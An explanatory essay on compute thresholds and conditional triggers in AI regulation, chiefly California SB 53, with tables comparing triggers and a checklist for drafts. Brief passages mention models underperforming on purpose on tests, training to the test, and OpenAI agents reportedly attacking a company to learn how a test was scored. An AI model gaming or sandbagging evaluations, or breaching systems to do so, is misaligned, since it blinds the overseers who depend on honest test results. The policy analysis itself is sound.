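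A run that reached the line of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, which only a handful of companies could have paid in 2023. This estimate assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that speed, the run takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

### How the threshold aged

Training has become more efficient, so a fixed computation threshold corresponds to more capability every year. The Reason Foundation uses a doubling time of 16 months for training efficiency. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer could match an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about one-fifth of the computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a doubling every eight months, which would lower the fraction to about one twenty-fifth.

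The effect is already visible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used considerably fewer, and the figure includes the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. A reply there points out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's most powerful models, such as Mythos, used more.

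Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. Anthropic could therefore remain covered by the law while most of its new models were exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release.

A different problem is that training thresholds leave out the computation a model uses when it runs. Newer models often work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents may keep working for hours. Two models with identical training can therefore achieve very different results, depending on how much computation their users buy. SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), but none used after that. Leicht argued in 2025 that this shift had already made thresholds based on the initial training run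 confusing, and that the models of the day would have been hard to classify under SB 1047's threshold.

The threshold can also cover too much. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that as computing gets cheaper, more companies may cross 10^26, including some well behind the frontier. A single number can thus cover harmless models that were trained inefficiently, as well as miss dangerous ones that were trained efficiently. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem, finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

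A lower threshold would cover the efficient models, and most treaty proposals use one. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. But at 10^24 the same run needs only about 290 chips, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites. Efficient training therefore weakens a treaty more than it weakens a domestic law, because a treaty relies on finding the chips, while a domestic law can require companies to report.

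### Alternatives to counting operations

According to SB 53, a good definition should let developers tell before training whether it covers them, use a simple test, and let outsiders check the answer. The ratings in the table are judgements of how well five triggers meet roughly those standards.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Mostly | Partly, from chips and power use | Misses efficient models |
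| Company's spending on AI | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts | Slowly, but it misses small firms and cheap copies |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with the company's data | Keeps up with efficiency but ignores later training |
| Tested capabilities | No | Yes, with access to the model | The aim stays right, but the tests wear out |
| Agency's decision | Only if the agency gives notice | If it publishes reasons | Depends on the agency's staff and speed |

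In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), SB 1047 critic Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, because much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, not on one model's training run. A spending threshold would probably have kept Anthropic's efficient models within a law's scope, but it would not cover a small group that modified a downloaded model.

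Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

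Capability tests measure the danger most closely, but their results arrive late. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish in *Regulating Algorithms* between rules that apply before training, between training and release, and after release. They see an opportunity in the middle stage, which avoids the rigidity of rules set before training. For frontier AI, even that stage may be too late to prevent some harms, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

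Drafters can combine triggers based on size and capability. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed several measures of size, including $500 million a year in AI research spending and training above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a company would also have needed a system above a capability threshold defined by the new commission. Requiring both tests is a weakness, because a company that met only one would escape the rules. A better rule would use spending or computation to decide who must register and allow testing, and reserve the expensive duties for models whose test results justify them.

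### The case for conditional rules

A conditional rule is passed now but takes effect only when a stated test is met or a stated event occurs. Open Philanthropy observes that such rules are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can vote for the same text. If the later date is right, the rule imposes very little burden before then.

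A conditional rule also gives legislators time to negotiate, and an agency time to hire staff and prepare forms, before the danger arrives and the duties take effect. Under such a rule, companies know in advance what will happen, which Anthropic did not in June 2026.

The trigger has to be an early warning sign, since people still need time to comply after it occurs. Suppose, for example, that a law had imposed strict security duties six months after any model took over AISI's small, weakly defended test network. That happened in April 2026, so the duties would have begun in October, before AISI reported that models could break into a hardened network. If the trigger had been breaking into the hardened network, the duties would begin in mid-2027.

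A government may also accept a treaty more readily if it limits everyone's future systems than if it stops the government's own companies today. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which models above a compute threshold would need audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Another proposal they review would ban development above an "unacceptable risk" level until adequate controls exist. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is similar.

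### Leicht's objections to conditional rules

Leicht thinks conditional rules work very badly in practice, however elegant they look in theory. He objects that any trigger will be either vague or open to gaming. If an expert panel decides when a rule takes effect, companies can't predict when it will start. If the trigger is a specific test result, developers can train their models for the test, or make a dangerous model do badly on purpose.

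Even a numerical threshold can be vague, as Anthropic's voluntary safety policy shows. The policy includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" the company's progress, defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's investigation of the company that it appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's own estimate was too uncertain to establish whether it had.

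Gaming the tests is also a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company largely to find out how a test was scored. Independent testers can make gaming harder by keeping some tests secret and using several at once. Drafters can also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the duty begins on a set date unless the developer shows that its model is below the line. Doing badly on purpose would then be riskier, because an unconvincing result would not exempt the developer from the duty.

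The consequences of the trigger also matter. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A passed test is therefore a good reason to require closer examination, but not to impose an automatic ban. If the trigger leads only to an audit, the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary audit. Leicht's objection is strongest against conditional bans and much weaker against conditional scrutiny.

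His other objection is that legislators want to show voters that they have dealt with a problem, and a conditional law is designed to do nothing for some time, perhaps forever. He grants that this matters less for issues that few voters follow, but many voters now follow AI.

Legislators do sometimes pass laws that have no immediate effect. By 2022, thirteen American states had passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Legislators evidently saw some benefit in passing them, because many of their voters cared intensely about the issue. But no test of an AI model is as clear a trigger as the court overturning *Roe*. The sponsor of an AI bill could also combine the conditional part with a provision that starts at once, such as whistleblower protection, and campaign on that provision.

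### Conditional provisions already in force

Every compute threshold is a simple conditional rule, since the duties begin when a developer crosses it. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, and designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks in question. Together, these provisions address several of the problems described above, but they rely heavily on the Commission's judgement.

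A less obvious example is SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use for catastrophic risk and the precautions they will take. The state can seek penalties from a company that doesn't follow its own framework, which gives some legal force to the companies' if-then promises. But the companies write the tests and can revise them, which is one reason the November recommendations would have the state set the standards.

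### A checklist for judging a draft

The last column applies the checklist to SB 53.

| Question | What to look for | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the draft assume about the technology? | A stated assumption, and a way to notice when it fails | That training computation identifies the riskiest models; a yearly review checks this |
| Who can change it? | Someone who can adjust the numbers without a new law | Only the Legislature; the technology department advises |
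| How fast? | Quicker than the technology makes the rule obsolete | Yearly advice, then a new bill, which took nearly nine months for SB 53 itself |
| What happens if nobody acts? | A tolerable result, such as a simpler duty or an updated number | The 10^26 line stays in place indefinitely |

SB 53 is weakest on the last question. The Legislature could fix this by letting the department's recommended definition take effect after, say, 90 days unless legislators pass a law to stop it. The department would need clear limits on how much it could change the definition, and companies would need notice before a model already in training came under the law.
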